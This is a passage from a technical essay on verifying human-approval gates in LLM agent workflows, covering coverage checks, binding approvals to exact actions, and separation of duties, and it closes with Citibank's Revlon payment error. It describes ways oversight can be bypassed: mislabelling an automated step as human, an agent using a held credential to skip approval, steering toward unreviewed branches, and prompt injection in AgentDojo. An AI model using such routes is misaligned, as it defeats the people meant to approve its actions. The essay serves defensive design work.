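*Agentproof* reports tests on 18 workflows, six in LangGraph and four in each of the other frameworks. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one could never reach its exit, one had wrongly typed edges at a router, and one had a tool node with no declared tools. Ten of the 18 had no human gate.

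These figures don't show how common such faults are, because the team wrote the workflows itself and deliberately included known mistakes. The five defects do show that the tool finds the kind of fault it was built to find. The ten workflows flagged by the basic check had no human node at all, though many may not have needed one. The paper reports one false positive for this check and a precision of 0.75, excluding arguable cases, which implies that only three of the ten were clear violations and six were arguable.

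The evaluation doesn't report how many workflows had both a gate and a path around it. The paper says the coverage check would catch such a bypass, and this follows from the proof, but the table of defects has no entry for one. The survey of n8n templates by Tang and colleagues doesn't report a count either, so these two studies don't show how often a real gate has a forgotten route around it.

One result shows the advantage of searching every path. The team checked ten random runs of each workflow against the temporal policies. In one workflow, all ten runs missed a path in which an email was drafted and no human review followed, but the product construction found it.

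The structural checks are fast enough to be practical. They took about 105 milliseconds on artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes and about 10,700 edges, far larger than the workflows in the test set, which had 5 to 12 nodes. Extracting the graph from real code takes longer. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a different tool that recovers graphs from source code. Its median analysis time on 5,399 agent programs from GitHub was about 14 seconds, a delay worth accepting to help prevent a bad payment.

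### A node with "human" in its name

By default, *Agentproof* identifies human nodes in LangGraph pipelines by looking for the word "human" in their names. The paper calls this brittle and reports it as the main source of classification errors. If a developer names the review step "manager-approval", the tool classifies it as an LLM node and raises a false alarm, even though the step does wait for a manager.

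The opposite error, classifying an automated step as human, is worse. Suppose an LLM step called "humanize-email" rewrites drafts in a friendlier tone before a tool sends them. Because its name contains "human", the checking tool would classify it as a human node. The coverage check would then delete it, find no other path to the sending tool and report that every email passes through a person. The mathematics would be correct, but it would prove only that every path contains a node labelled as human.

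This also weakens the protection against sabotage. The threat model in *Agentproof* includes an attacker who can edit the workflow, perhaps to add a branch around a required approval, but can't change the checker. With the default setting, such an attacker could instead replace the reviewer with an automatic step and keep the word "human" in its name.

The team lists three better methods: detecting LangGraph's markers for a pause before or after a node, detecting code that waits for input, and asking developers to label human nodes explicitly. It gives the markers priority for the next release. But LangChain advises against using those markers for human approval and recommends them only for debugging. For approval, it recommends a function called "interrupt", which a developer can place anywhere in a node's code, make conditional, or put inside a tool. The planned detector would miss a real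 gate built this way.

An approval inside a tool has no node of its own. If pay-large itself pauses for approval, every path to it has a gate, including the faulty one through the retry step, but both checks fail because the graph has no human node. Wang and colleagues use a graph that suits this case because it represents approvals as guards on transitions. Each transition is a triple (a, g, t), meaning that agent a can call tool t subject to guard g, or with no guard. In their example, an email tool is set to always require approval, so the transition from the agent to the tool has a guard. Coverage then means that every transition into a sensitive tool has an approval guard.

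But their guards also include automatic validation and permission checks, so someone still has to determine which guards involve a person. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) analyzed 67 repositories of agent code and found possible guards for 3,075 of 23,866 security-sensitive operations, about 13%. It records each one with a "may guard" edge, because seeing a guard in the code doesn't prove that the guard is complete or effective.

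Even perfect detection of interrupts would prove only that the program waits for a value, which LangChain accepts from either a script or a manager. An explicit label may be the most reliable of the four methods, but it relies on the developer's claim that a person will be there.

Temporal rules also depend on names. *Agentproof* defines its graph search so that only tool nodes can emit a tool's name, while a human node emits only its kind. The "approve" in the deployment rule therefore refers to a tool named "approve", whatever that tool does. Kekatos and colleagues had a similar problem when they used keywords to identify approvals in recorded runs. Their keyword "ack", short for "acknowledge", also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools, and some tools that only read data were counted as approvals. After they corrected both errors, their rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, up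 from 61.6%.

### Where the software and the graph can differ

A coverage proof applies to the running pipeline only if the graph matches it. *Agentproof* defines a correct extraction as one in which every step of the workflow has a node, every node has a step, and an edge exists exactly where the workflow permits a transition. A missing edge is a more serious error than an extra one because it can hide a path around the gate, so that the check passes when it should fail. An extra edge can cause a false alarm, which wastes some of a developer's time.

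The extraction found every node and edge in 27 test cases, but those used simplified stand-ins for real workflows, and real code is messier. Wang and colleagues inspected 100 agents that had access to powerful tools but that their program had not reported. In nine of them, the program had missed a way for prompts to influence a dangerous tool. The causes included tools attached only at runtime and custom wrappers around commands. When Tang and colleagues built graphs from n8n templates, they left out any connection they could not resolve. That is reasonable in a survey of thousands of workflows, but not in a proof of coverage, because an omitted connection might let an action skip the reviewer.

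The proof also treats every conditional branch as possible. Suppose the developer repairs the retry step so that it returns to whichever step failed. The graph now has conditional edges from retry to both draft and pay-large. The check still reports the path from draft through retry to payment, although the pipeline should never take it. The team has not measured how often such false alarms occur. The warning is still useful because the retry step may have recorded the wrong step as the failed one. Treating every branch as possible also covers an agent that deliberately steers towards an unreviewed branch, as long as that branch is in the graph. Developers can avoid this false alarm by writing two separate retry steps, which also makes the pipeline safer.

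The last major assumption is that the graph stays the same while the pipeline runs. LangGraph doesn't guarantee this. LangChain's *Graph API* documentation describes a "Command" object that lets a node choose the next node as it runs. The developer annotates the node with its permitted destinations, and LangGraph uses the annotation to draw the edges. If the annotation omits pay-large, an extractor that relies on the drawn edges will miss that route. LangGraph also still follows the node's ordinary edges, so a draft could go to the reviewer and the bank at the same time.

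A developer can also change the edges while a run is paused, and LangChain resumes the run on the new graph. Suppose the old invoice graph goes from draft to supplier check, then to review and payment, and a new version puts the review before the supplier check. Both versions have full coverage. But an invoice waiting in the supplier check when the new version arrives will go to payment without review, because it hadn't reached the review in the old graph and is already past it in the new one. Checking each version separately can't reveal this. The company needs to finish paused runs on the version they started with, or also check the transition between versions.

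Many agents don't follow a detailed graph. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that static analysis works only for finite graphs specified in advance, and describes planning during the run as the dominant mode in realistic deployments. Such an agent's graph may consist of an LLM node and a set of tools, with edges in both directions. Since the agent can call any tool at any moment, a gate covers every path only if it is immediately in front of the tool or inside it.

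A program can enforce the required order of steps while the agent works. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), an LLM agent responded to a simulated computer incident, and a monitor checked each proposed step against temporal rules before it took effect. Ordinary application code, not the LLM, determined whether an approval was valid. The monitor blocked a destructive repair when the approval was missing or too old. Each scenario ran only once, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its reliability.

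A monitor can enforce coverage only if approvals are recorded as events in the same log as the actions. Kekatos and colleagues applied their rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. The records contained no approvals, so the rule "no risky action without an earlier approval" became "no risky action", and the monitor flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs.

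Coverage also requires that the agent can't reach the tool by another route. *Guarded Commits* (2026) considers a coding agent that proposes changes to a program, which a person must approve before they are merged. If the agent holds a credential for the merge service, it can call the service directly and skip the approval, even if every path in the graph includes one. The merge workflow must keep the credential inside a component that checks for approval first. When an external system handles approvals, the software that runs the workflow can't require a completed approval on every path. In the invoice pipeline, the equivalent safeguard is to give the bank's password only to the code behind pay-large.

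## Binding: tying the approval to the action carried out

Suppose the agent drafts a payment of 4,800 to a supplier. An accountant checks the draft against the invoice and approves it. The agent then reads the file again, adds a zero by mistake and overwrites the stored draft. The payment code loads the draft and sends 48,000 to the bank. This run satisfies coverage because it went through the review before pay-large. The model has no event for overwriting the draft, so the trace is the same as for a run that paid 4,800.

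This run lacks binding, the property that the action carried out is exactly the one that was approved, under the same evidence and policy. The temporal rule of Kekatos and colleagues, that every destructive action a needs an earlier approval of a, seems to require binding already. But it depends on how the software identifies a. If it uses the invoice number, the payments of 4,800 and 48,000 are the same action and the rule holds. A stricter version uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data and that changes if the data change:

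□ ∀h. (paid(h) → ⧫approved(h))

Here h is the hash of the supplier, account number, amount and invoice number together. The payment of 48,000 has a different hash from the approved draft, so it violates the rule.

Payment law contains a narrower version of this idea. Under the EU rules in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the code that authenticates a payment must correspond to the amount and payee the payer agreed to, and changing either invalidates the code. Agent software is less consistent. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) and *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) report deployed tools that failed to bind approvals to actions.

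### How a guarded commit works

Before agents, the person who approved a code merge on GitHub typically also held the credential that authorized it, which tied the approval to the action. *Guarded Commits* proposes a way to restore that connection in agent pipelines. For invoices, it would work as follows:

1. A component called the transaction manager opens a transaction for the invoice. It fixes the version of the approval policy and the part of the ledger visible at that moment. The ledger is append-only, so software can add records but can't alter old ones.
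2. A validator checks the planned steps and lists the approval that each path to pay-large requires.
3. Software gathers the evidence that the policy demands, such as the invoice and the purchase order, and stores it as a snapshot. The review screen has to display these stored items, and the system logs which version of the display software it used.
4. The accountant approves, edits or rejects the draft. The ledger service appends a record of the decision, with the accountant's identity and credentials, the time, the policy version, the snapshot and the hash of the approved draft.
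5. The software that runs the pipeline records the path that the run actually took. The LLM never supplies this record.
6. An adapter, the only component with the bank's password, compares the pending payment with the ledger. It pays only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What the adapter requires | Approved 4,800, pending 48,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Path | The run followed a path in the validated plan and obtained the kind of approval that this path requires | Holds |
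| Policy and ledger | The reviewer decided under the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start | Holds |
| Identity | The hash of the pending payment matches the hash in the approval record | Fails |
| Reuse and automation | If the decision came from an earlier case or an automatic rule, it passes the tests for such decisions | Does not apply, because the accountant made a fresh decision |

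The adapter therefore blocks the payment, and the accountant can look at the new amount. If the accountant had edited the draft instead of approving it, the record would hold three hashes, one each for the original, the change and the result. The payment would then have to match the result.

The adapter can use a decision only once per transaction. If the bank's service times out, the adapter retries with a key derived from the approval record, so a bank that recognises repeated keys will pay only once.

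All of this depends on credential confinement, meaning that only the adapter can use the credential for the action. The paper suggests three ways to achieve it. The transaction manager can issue a short-lived token that works for one transaction and one draft, the network can block every route to the bank except through the adapter, or the operating system can isolate the agent from the password. With confinement in place, an attacker who controls the agent can prevent payments but can't forge an approval. An attacker who controls the transaction manager, the validator, the adapter or the ledger service can defeat the scheme.

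### When the approval no longer stands

None of the four conditions requires a fresh approval to still be valid at the moment of payment. Suppose the accountant approves the 4,800, then hears that a fraudster has taken over the supplier's account and withdraws the approval. The draft hasn't changed, so its hash still matches.

Santos-Grueiro's proposal, commit-time authorization, covers this case. When the action takes effect, the system must find at least one complete justification for it. A justification J has up to five parts: a live approval, facts that are still current, finished prerequisites, an exact match with the action, and a permitted route. All the parts must belong to the same justification:

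∃J ∀s. valid(J, s)

where s ranges over the required parts. The weaker rule ∀s ∃J. valid(J, s) allows each part to come from a different justification, and it can authorize a payment that nobody approved. Suppose one accountant approves the payment while the supplier's record is at version 7. The record changes to version 8, and a second accountant approves the payment under the new version but then withdraws. A program that checks the parts separately finds a live approval (the one for version 7) and an approval that refers to the current record (the withdrawn one), so it pays. Yet no live approval covers the payment under version 8.

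Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that under the strict rule every recorded action has a complete justification at the moment it takes effect. The proof assumes that no action bypasses the check, that the check and the action form one indivisible step, and that the policy lists every relevant fact.

The indivisible step is hard to arrange for the invoice pipeline because the company controls the approvals and the bank controls the money. For such cases, Santos-Grueiro uses a reservation, which is a permission that can be used only once, for one exact action, and expires after a set time. The bank would have to accept and check these reservations. Even then, withdrawing an approval may not stop the payment, because the reservation can remain valid until it expires.

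Santos-Grueiro also tested the idea with coding agents that had to publish a bug fix. After the owner silently withdrew approval, a release service that checked only for changes to the code published all 12 fixes from three of the models. A service that also checked the approval published none of them to the forbidden destination.

### Tests on plans and past decisions

The evidence for guarded commits is more limited. The team generated 999 synthetic plans across 333 branching layouts and injected three kinds of fault: a missing approval step, an approval of the wrong kind, and an approval that covered only some paths. The validator accepted every correct plan and rejected every faulty one. The test covers only the path condition and used faults the team chose. The plans also had no loops, so someone would have to unroll the invoice pipeline's edits and retries into a finite plan before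 validating it.

The team then converted 271,035 public traces of human decisions into ledger records. The traces covered 33,056 code changes written by agents on GitHub, 236,532 machine translations from Wikimedia's translation tool, and 1,447 suggestions from a writing assistant. Of these, 252,386 included the item the person had decided on, and replaying them reproduced the recorded hash every time. The ledger format can therefore preserve what a reviewer decided on. But the paper reports no test in which an item changed after approval, so the case of the 48,000 payment is supported only by reasoning from the design.

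The team also used the traces to estimate how many reviews a system could skip by reusing earlier decisions or adding automatic rules. A disagreement is a case where the system's decision differs from the person's.

| Traces | Skipped by reuse alone | Disagreement, all cases | Skipped by reuse and rules | Disagreement, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
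| Translations | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions (no rule) | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

One rule caused the jump in disagreement for translations. It skipped review if a passage was short, came from a subject area classed as low-risk, and passed automatic terminology and structure checks. The rule skipped a further 8.21% of all reviews and added 5.20 percentage points of disagreement, so people had made a different decision in about 63% of the cases it skipped.

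Keyword searches through all 25,004 disagreements in skipped translations suggested reasons for 3,444 of them. In most of these, the translator had smoothed clumsy wording or moved phrases, which the automatic checks didn't test for. The team didn't verify these reasons by hand, and a disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since many translators polish text that is already acceptable. Still, the adapter would have accepted these translations, because it requires only that the rule's own checks pass. The ledger identified which rule was responsible.

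The experiment compared guarded commits with a policy of reviewing everything, not with a deployed approval pipeline such as GitHub's protected branches combined with its approval gates for agents. Nobody has therefore shown that the design would stop more bad actions in practice than the controls companies already have.

### What the record proves

If the four conditions hold and the trusted components work, the ledger shows who approved the payment, when, under which policy and with what evidence on the screen. An ordinary audit table records only the name and verdict. An investigator using the ledger could see, for example, that the snapshot included the agent's summary but not the original invoice.

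The ledger can't show that anyone read the evidence. A short proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) helps explain why. Suppose two possible histories leave identical records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other. Any rule that judges the claim from the records must give the same verdict in both, so a rule that is never wrong must answer "undecidable". Zhao uses this to show that if only the agent's own log records an approval, the log can't support the claim that a person approved.

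The same argument applies to whether the approver read what they approved. An accountant who checks a payment carefully and one who approves it without looking can leave identical ledger entries, so no rule based only on the ledger can establish that anyone examined the payment. Zhao likewise lists the approver's understanding among the things that even complete records cannot establish.

People do approve unsafe actions even with the evidence in front of them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has said that an external auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, but it built the file from the raw invoice rows. Binding doesn't help here, because it ensures only that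 the auditor receives the exact file the reviewer approved.

Participants who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the exact arguments approved 43.3%, and those who saw the exact arguments, the original instructions and a full log of events approved 32.5%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, rearranged to state the consequence of the action, and approved 24.2%. The difference between the third and fourth groups could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

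Each group had only 20 people, and unsafe requests were probably far more common than in ordinary work, so these rates may not carry over to a real accounts department. But the group with the full log approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests, and a guarded-commit ledger would correctly record that the relevant evidence was on the screen for each approval.

### Approvals without a fresh judgment

*Guarded Commits* also allows an approval step labelled "human" to proceed without a new decision by a person. The system can reuse an earlier decision if the policy version is the same, the current case matches the earlier one, and the earlier reviewer's credentials are still sufficient. It then appends a new record that points back to the original. The new record can't itself be reused, which prevents long chains of copies.

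The hard part is defining a match. Suppose a company pays its landlord 4,800 every month. If the comparison includes the invoice number, no two invoices match, so reuse saves no work. If it leaves the number out, next month's rent matches, but so does a duplicate of this month's invoice. The paper notes that reuse is safe only if the comparison includes everything relevant to the decision, or if a separate check covers what it omits. Both conditions require someone to know in advance what will be relevant.

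Even a good match changes what the approval means. The accountant judged last month's invoice, and the software found this month's invoice equivalent, but it doesn't follow that the accountant judged this month's invoice. The original decision may not have come from a person either, because the design also accepts automatic rules that the policy permits.

The ledger shows whether each decision came from a person, a reused record or a rule, so a company that wants a fresh decision can forbid reuse and automation in its policy for pay-large. A modeller can then prove that every large payment has a new approval entered under a reviewer's account.

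### Automatic approval for verified skills

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a more general way to reduce the number of approvals. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of task, such as processing invoices. Its manifest lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or making payments. Metere argues that people who must approve every irreversible action will start to rubber-stamp them, so a skill should be able to qualify for automatic approval.

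| Level | What the skill needs | Who decides on irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | A person, every time |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined it and vouches that it stays within its listed capabilities | Software approves listed actions automatically; others go through the normal approval process |
| Tested | It has also passed trials with agents instructed to be destructive | As for "declared", with a running comparison of the log and the actual changes |
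| Formal | A computer-checkable proof shows that it stays within its listed capabilities | As for "tested" |

The concern about too many approval requests is reasonable. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 of 290 reports involved actions that ran without a prompt, often because users faced hundreds of prompts per session. If people will skip some approvals anyway, it is better to choose which ones by examining the software than by how tired the user is.

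Verification and binding address different risks. To reach the "tested" level, a skill must pass a check that every actual change corresponds to an approved and executed action in the log. In 27,000 simulated runs, this check caught every injected fault and raised no false alarms. However, it compares only the type of operation and its target. Metere notes that it doesn't cover, among other things, the content written or the value transferred. If the log shows an approved payment to a supplier, the check passes even if the approved amount was 4,800 and the supplier received 48,000.

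The "formal" level doesn't close this gap. In Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, the property to prove is

C(τ) ⊆ D

where C(τ) is the set of capabilities that appear in a run τ and D is the set that the skill declares. The LLM itself remains unverified, and the proof treats it as an adversary that can request anything. For an invoice skill that declares the capability to pay, the proof can rule out deleting files or publishing data. It can't rule out a payment to the wrong supplier, because such a payment uses the same declared capability as a correct one.

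The lower levels also depend on how well someone can vet a skill. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports that a Cisco scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. Testing what a skill does when it runs seems to work better. *SkillSentry* (2026), which does this, reports catching about 96% of harmful skills on one benchmark while rarely rejecting harmless ones.

Some systems also let agents create their own skills. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), new skills that pass the required evaluations enter the library automatically by default, but an organisation can require a person to approve any skill that uses certain tools. This approval covers a procedure rather than a particular payment, so a company that wants someone to judge each large payment would still need a separate approval tied to the exact amount and account.

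## Separation of duties: requiring different people to approve

An approval tied to the exact payment can still come from the wrong person. Suppose Ana, who works in accounts, prepares a payment of 4,800 to a company she secretly owns and then approves it herself. The approval comes before the payment, and the payment's hash matches the record, so coverage and binding both hold. To stop her, her employer needs separation of duties, a rule that different people must perform certain steps.

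The usual reason for the rule is to limit fraud. Wang and Li explain in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* that a task that needs two people can be abused only if both collude, which deters fraud and helps control it. Companies also expect a second person to catch honest mistakes, but this argument is weaker because two people can make the same mistake without colluding.

For a payment a, the rule in its simplest form is

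prepared(p, a) ∧ approved(q, a) → p ≠ q

A gate can enforce separation of duties by comparing the preparer's account with the approver's and refusing the approval if they match. But in an agent pipeline, the preparer is often the agent. If the log lists the agent's own account as the preparer, Ana can tell the agent to draft a payment and then approve it herself without breaking the rule, because the accounts differ. Crampton and Gutin (2018), in *Constraint Expressions and Workflow Satisfiability*, describe workflow steps as triggered by a person or by a software agent under a person's control. On that view, the model should count Ana as the preparer. If the agent collects invoices from an inbox without instructions from anyone, there is no human preparer, and the rule ensures only that one person is involved.

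Edits cause a similar problem. A reviewer who changes the amount at the gate has prepared part of the payment. If the edited draft goes back to the same reviewer, they approve their own figure. A careful modeller would therefore treat an edit as preparation and require someone else to approve the result.

### Assigning people to steps

Rules about who may do what can make a process impossible to finish. The workflow satisfiability problem is to find out whether they do. Fong (2018), in *Results in Workflow Resiliency*, defines a policy as a tuple

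(S, ≤, U, A, C)

S is the set of steps, ≤ is their order and U is the set of users. A specifies which users are authorised to perform which steps, and C is the set of constraints. A plan is a function θ that assigns a user to each step. It is valid if every user is authorised for their assigned steps and the plan breaks no constraint. Separation of duties between steps s₁ and s₂ is the constraint that different users perform them, written θ(s₁) ≠ θ(s₂). The policy is satisfiable if it has at least one valid plan.

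Suppose the company now wants three people to handle each large payment. One gives the agent the invoice and submits the agent's draft, which counts as preparing the payment. Another checks the draft, and a third approves it. Ana and Ben may prepare payments; Ana, Ben and Caro may check them; and only Caro may approve them. These authorisations alone allow 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 assignments.

| Prepares | Checks | Approves | Valid? |
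|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | Caro | No, Ana has two steps |
| Ana | Ben | Caro | Yes |
| Ana | Caro | Caro | No, Caro has two steps |
| Ben | Ana | Caro | Yes |
| Ben | Ben | Caro | No, Ben has two steps |
| Ben | Caro | Caro | No, Caro has two steps |

Caro's permission to check payments is useless, because Caro is always needed as the approver. It can also leave a payment stuck. Suppose Ana prepares a payment and Caro checks it before Ben does. This breaks no rule, because Caro may check payments and didn't prepare this one. But now nobody can approve it, because the only approver has already checked it.

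Crampton and Gutin describe how a system can avoid this. Before the system lets someone perform a step, it keeps the assignments already made, adds the proposed one and solves the satisfiability problem again. It refuses if no valid plan remains, so here it would not let Caro check the payment and would wait for Ben.

This test is still necessary when separation of duties is guaranteed, because a company needs to know both that every completed payment obeys the rule and that its staff can complete one. The statement "no large payment goes out unless three different people have handled it" is true of a pipeline in which no large payment can ever go out. The soundness test can't be used to detect this problem either, because it doesn't cover who performs each task.

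### Hard in general, easy for short processes

The obvious way to find a valid plan is to try every possible plan. With n users and k steps, there are nᵏ of them. For 50 users and three steps, that is 125,000, which a computer can check in moments, but for ten steps it is almost 10¹⁷.

Wang and Li proved that the problem is NP-complete, even if the only constraints are that certain pairs of steps need different users. This means no known method solves every case quickly as the number of steps and users grows. Their proof uses graph colouring, where each step is a dot, each person is a colour, and a line joins any two steps that need different people. If everyone may perform every step, a valid plan is a way to colour the dots so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Any graph can arise in this way, so a fast method for assigning people would also be a fast method for colouring graphs,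 a problem already known to be NP-complete. The invoice example is a triangle, which needs three colours, and it is harder because each dot can take only some of them.

The hard cases in this proof have far more steps than people, and Wang and Li note that this is rare in real organisations. They also showed that the difficulty depends mainly on the number of steps when the constraints require only that the same person or different people perform certain steps.

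The reason is easiest to see when every constraint requires different people. In a process with k steps, any step that at least k people may perform can always be filled, because the other steps occupy at most k − 1 of them. A program can set such steps aside and fill them last. Each remaining step has at most k − 1 candidates, so the program tries at most (k − 1)ᵏ combinations. This is 8 for three steps and 1,024 for five, whereas trying every plan for five steps and 1,000 employees would mean 10¹⁵ combinations. An approval process with a handful of steps is therefore easy to check, however many people the company employs.

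Some useful rules fall outside this result. Wang and Li describe a university's grant proposal procedure in which reviewers must have no conflict of interest with the person who prepared the proposal. They point out that requiring two people does little to prevent fraud if the two are married. A model can list such relationships and bar any listed pair from acting as preparer and approver. But once an organisation can define its own relationships, the problem is hard even with few steps, in the sense that the computing time no longer separates into a part for the steps and a part for the staff. For three or four steps, trying every plan may still be good enough. The greater difficulty is probably keeping the list complete, because the model can only exclude relationships that somebody has recorded.

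### Who can be absent

A satisfiable process may still stop when someone is ill. Resiliency measures how many absences it can withstand. In Fong's notation, a policy is statically resilient for a number t if, for every set Δ of at most t users, there is a valid plan that uses only the remaining users, U ∖ Δ.

The invoice example isn't resilient even for t = 1, since any absence leaves two people for three steps, each needing a different person. More permissions wouldn't help, because even if Ana, Ben and Caro could each perform every step, one absence would rule out all six valid plans.

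The company needs a fourth person. If it adds Dev, who may check and approve, there are eight valid plans, and at least one still works when any one person is absent. If each person is at work on 95% of days, independently of the others, the company can assemble a full team on almost 99% of days, up from about 86%. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) describes research that calculates such probabilities using more realistic models of when people are available.

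Static resiliency assumes that absences happen before the run starts and that the run finishes quickly. Wang and Li define two stricter versions for longer runs. Under decremental resiliency, people can drop out between steps but don't return during the run. Under dynamic resiliency, they can return, and up to t people may be absent at each step.

Ana, Ben, Caro and Dev can handle one absence under the decremental version but not the dynamic one. Suppose Ana prepares a payment on Monday. If everyone is present on Tuesday, Ben should check it, because that leaves both Caro and Dev free to approve. But if Ben is away on Tuesday, Caro or Dev has to check. If Caro checks and Dev is ill on Wednesday, nobody can approve, even though Ben is back and only one person was absent on each day. In practice the company might wait for Dev, but the definition assumes that each step has to happen on time.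 Adding a fifth person who may only check would solve the problem.

Testing for resiliency is harder in general than testing for satisfiability, because a program has to consider every possible set of absences. Fong proved that the static version belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder than NP-complete ones, and Wang and Li had already shown that the other two versions are harder still. A team of four or five is small enough to check by hand, as above.

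Resiliency can also work against separation of duties, because every permission that covers an absence gives somebody more power. If the company lets Dev prepare payments too, Dev has permission for all three steps. Previously, Dev lacked the permissions to complete a payment alone, but now only the comparison of accounts at run time prevents it. *Resiliency policies in access control* (Li, Wang and Tripunitara, 2009) studies when the two aims are consistent and defines a policy that combines them.

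### When the rule blocks the work

Suppose Ana has prepared an urgent payment and Ben has checked it, but Caro, who must approve it, is in hospital. Dos Santos and Ranise describe such cases as a conflict between compliance and continuity. An administrator can give someone extra permissions, which departs from the original policy, or cancel the run, which stops the work. Some systems also let an absent person delegate their permissions to a colleague.

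None of these choices is easy in the example. Giving Ben permission to approve isn't enough, because Ben has already checked the payment. The administrator has to waive the rule requiring three different people or find someone new. If the administrator appoints Dev at five o'clock, the company has three different people with the right permissions. Dev has the power to stop the payment but may know nothing about the supplier, and so may lack what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

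The survey also describes a program that helps blocked runs finish. It searches past runs for the most similar one that succeeded. If no log of past runs is available, it calculates a way to reach the end that may break some of the model's rules. A guarantee proved for the original model doesn't cover a run that finishes this way. It also doesn't cover changes by an administrator, unless the modeller includes the administrator's powers in the model and proves the property for every change those powers permit.

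There is little evidence on how often companies choose each option. The survey by dos Santos and Ranise covers 78 publications, but these mostly develop models and algorithms, and the survey gives no figures for what administrators do. Records of real processes are a better source. In *Process Mining of Event Logs*, Chiu and Jans checked a company's complete event log for employees who violated separation-of-duties controls and for employees involved in several possible violations.

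Such a test can find a payment that one account both prepared and approved, but not one that Ana prepared herself and then approved with Caro's password, because the log shows two different accounts. A strict rule with no cover for absences gives people a reason to share passwords, so a company that adds separation of duties without enough staff could make its log look better without making the process safer.

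### Citibank's Revlon payment

On 11 August 2020, Citibank mistakenly sent $893,944,008.52 to lenders, even though three people had reviewed the transaction. This account comes from the Second Circuit's 2022 appeal ruling in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP*, which takes the facts almost word for word from the findings of the trial judge, Jesse Furman.

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. In August 2020 some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a new one, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest that had built up. It did not intend to repay the principal, which wasn't due until 2023.

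Citibank used a program called Flexcube for such payments. The easiest, and perhaps only, way to make this one was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. That triggered the interest payments to all the lenders. The staff then had to direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account for entries in which no money leaves the bank.

Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people. A maker entered the payment, a checker verified it, and an approver reviewed the work of both. The maker and the checker worked for the contractor Wipro in India, and the checker managed the maker's team. The approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

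To keep the principal inside the bank, the maker had to enter the wash account in three fields, "front", "fund" and "principal", but filled in only "principal". The maker, checker and approver all wrongly believed that this was enough. When asking for final approval, the checker noted that the principal was set to the wash account, and the approver gave permission to proceed.

Flexcube also displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, without stating the amount. The staff had reason to expect that warning even if they had filled in all three fields correctly, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank. The warning therefore gave them no way to tell a correct entry from one that would send almost $894 million too much.

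Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Some lenders' managers refused to return about $500 million, and in 2021 Furman ruled that they could keep it as repayment of a debt. The Second Circuit vacated that judgment in September 2022, holding that the recipients had notice of the mistake and that the lenders weren't yet entitled to repayment. The appeal was about when the law requires someone to return money received by mistake (restitution), and it didn't change the substance of the findings about the three reviewers.

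### One belief held three times

A process model of Citibank's procedure could have proved that no payment goes out until three different people have acted on it in the right order. According to the court, that is what happened. Binding also seems to have held, since nothing in the findings suggests that anyone changed the entry after the approver agreed to it. Flexcube carried out the entry that the three had approved, so a hash of the fields would have matched, but the three were wrong about what that entry would do.

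The constraint θ(s₁) ≠ θ(s₂) requires only that the reviewers be different people, and they were. The failure occurred because all three misunderstood Flexcube in the same way. A fourth reviewer with the same misunderstanding would also have approved the payment, so the value of another reviewer depends on how independent their judgment is.

A stricter constraint on who may review would probably not have helped. Citibank could have used relationships like those in Wang and Li's model to require an approver from outside the maker's team, or one who wasn't the maker's manager. The approver in Delaware already worked for a different employer on a different continent, but held the same mistaken belief. To exclude such an approver, the model would need a list of what each person believes about the software. If Citibank had known enough to write that list, it could have corrected the belief instead.

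This failure differed from rubber-stamping. Cigna's doctors reportedly never looked at the files, whereas Citibank's staff considered where the principal would go, which was the right question, and got the wrong answer. The two kinds of failure may overlap here, because the approver may have relied partly on the checker's note, and a finding about what people believed doesn't establish how carefully they looked. But the belief that one field was sufficient was enough to cause the error, because someone who held it could have studied the screen for ten minutes and would still have found that field correctly filled in.

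The remedies therefore differ too. Giving reviewers more time and fewer cases may reduce rubber-stamping, but Citibank's staff still wouldn't have known what the other two fields did. Training might have helped, and so might a screen showing the total about to leave the bank. A gate could also require the reviewer to enter the expected total and block the payment if the real one differed. The staff expected only interest to go out, so they would probably have noticed a difference of $894 million.

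The three reviewers could stop the payment and seem to have tried to judge it, but they lacked epistemic access because they did not know the principal would leave the bank.

Citi had another near miss in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that a payments employee missed the error, as did a second official assigned to check the transaction before it was processed. Fortune doesn't explain why, so they may have been inattentive or shared a misunderstanding. Either way, the process would have satisfied separation of duties. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the bank posted the payment. Citi reversed the payment several hours later.

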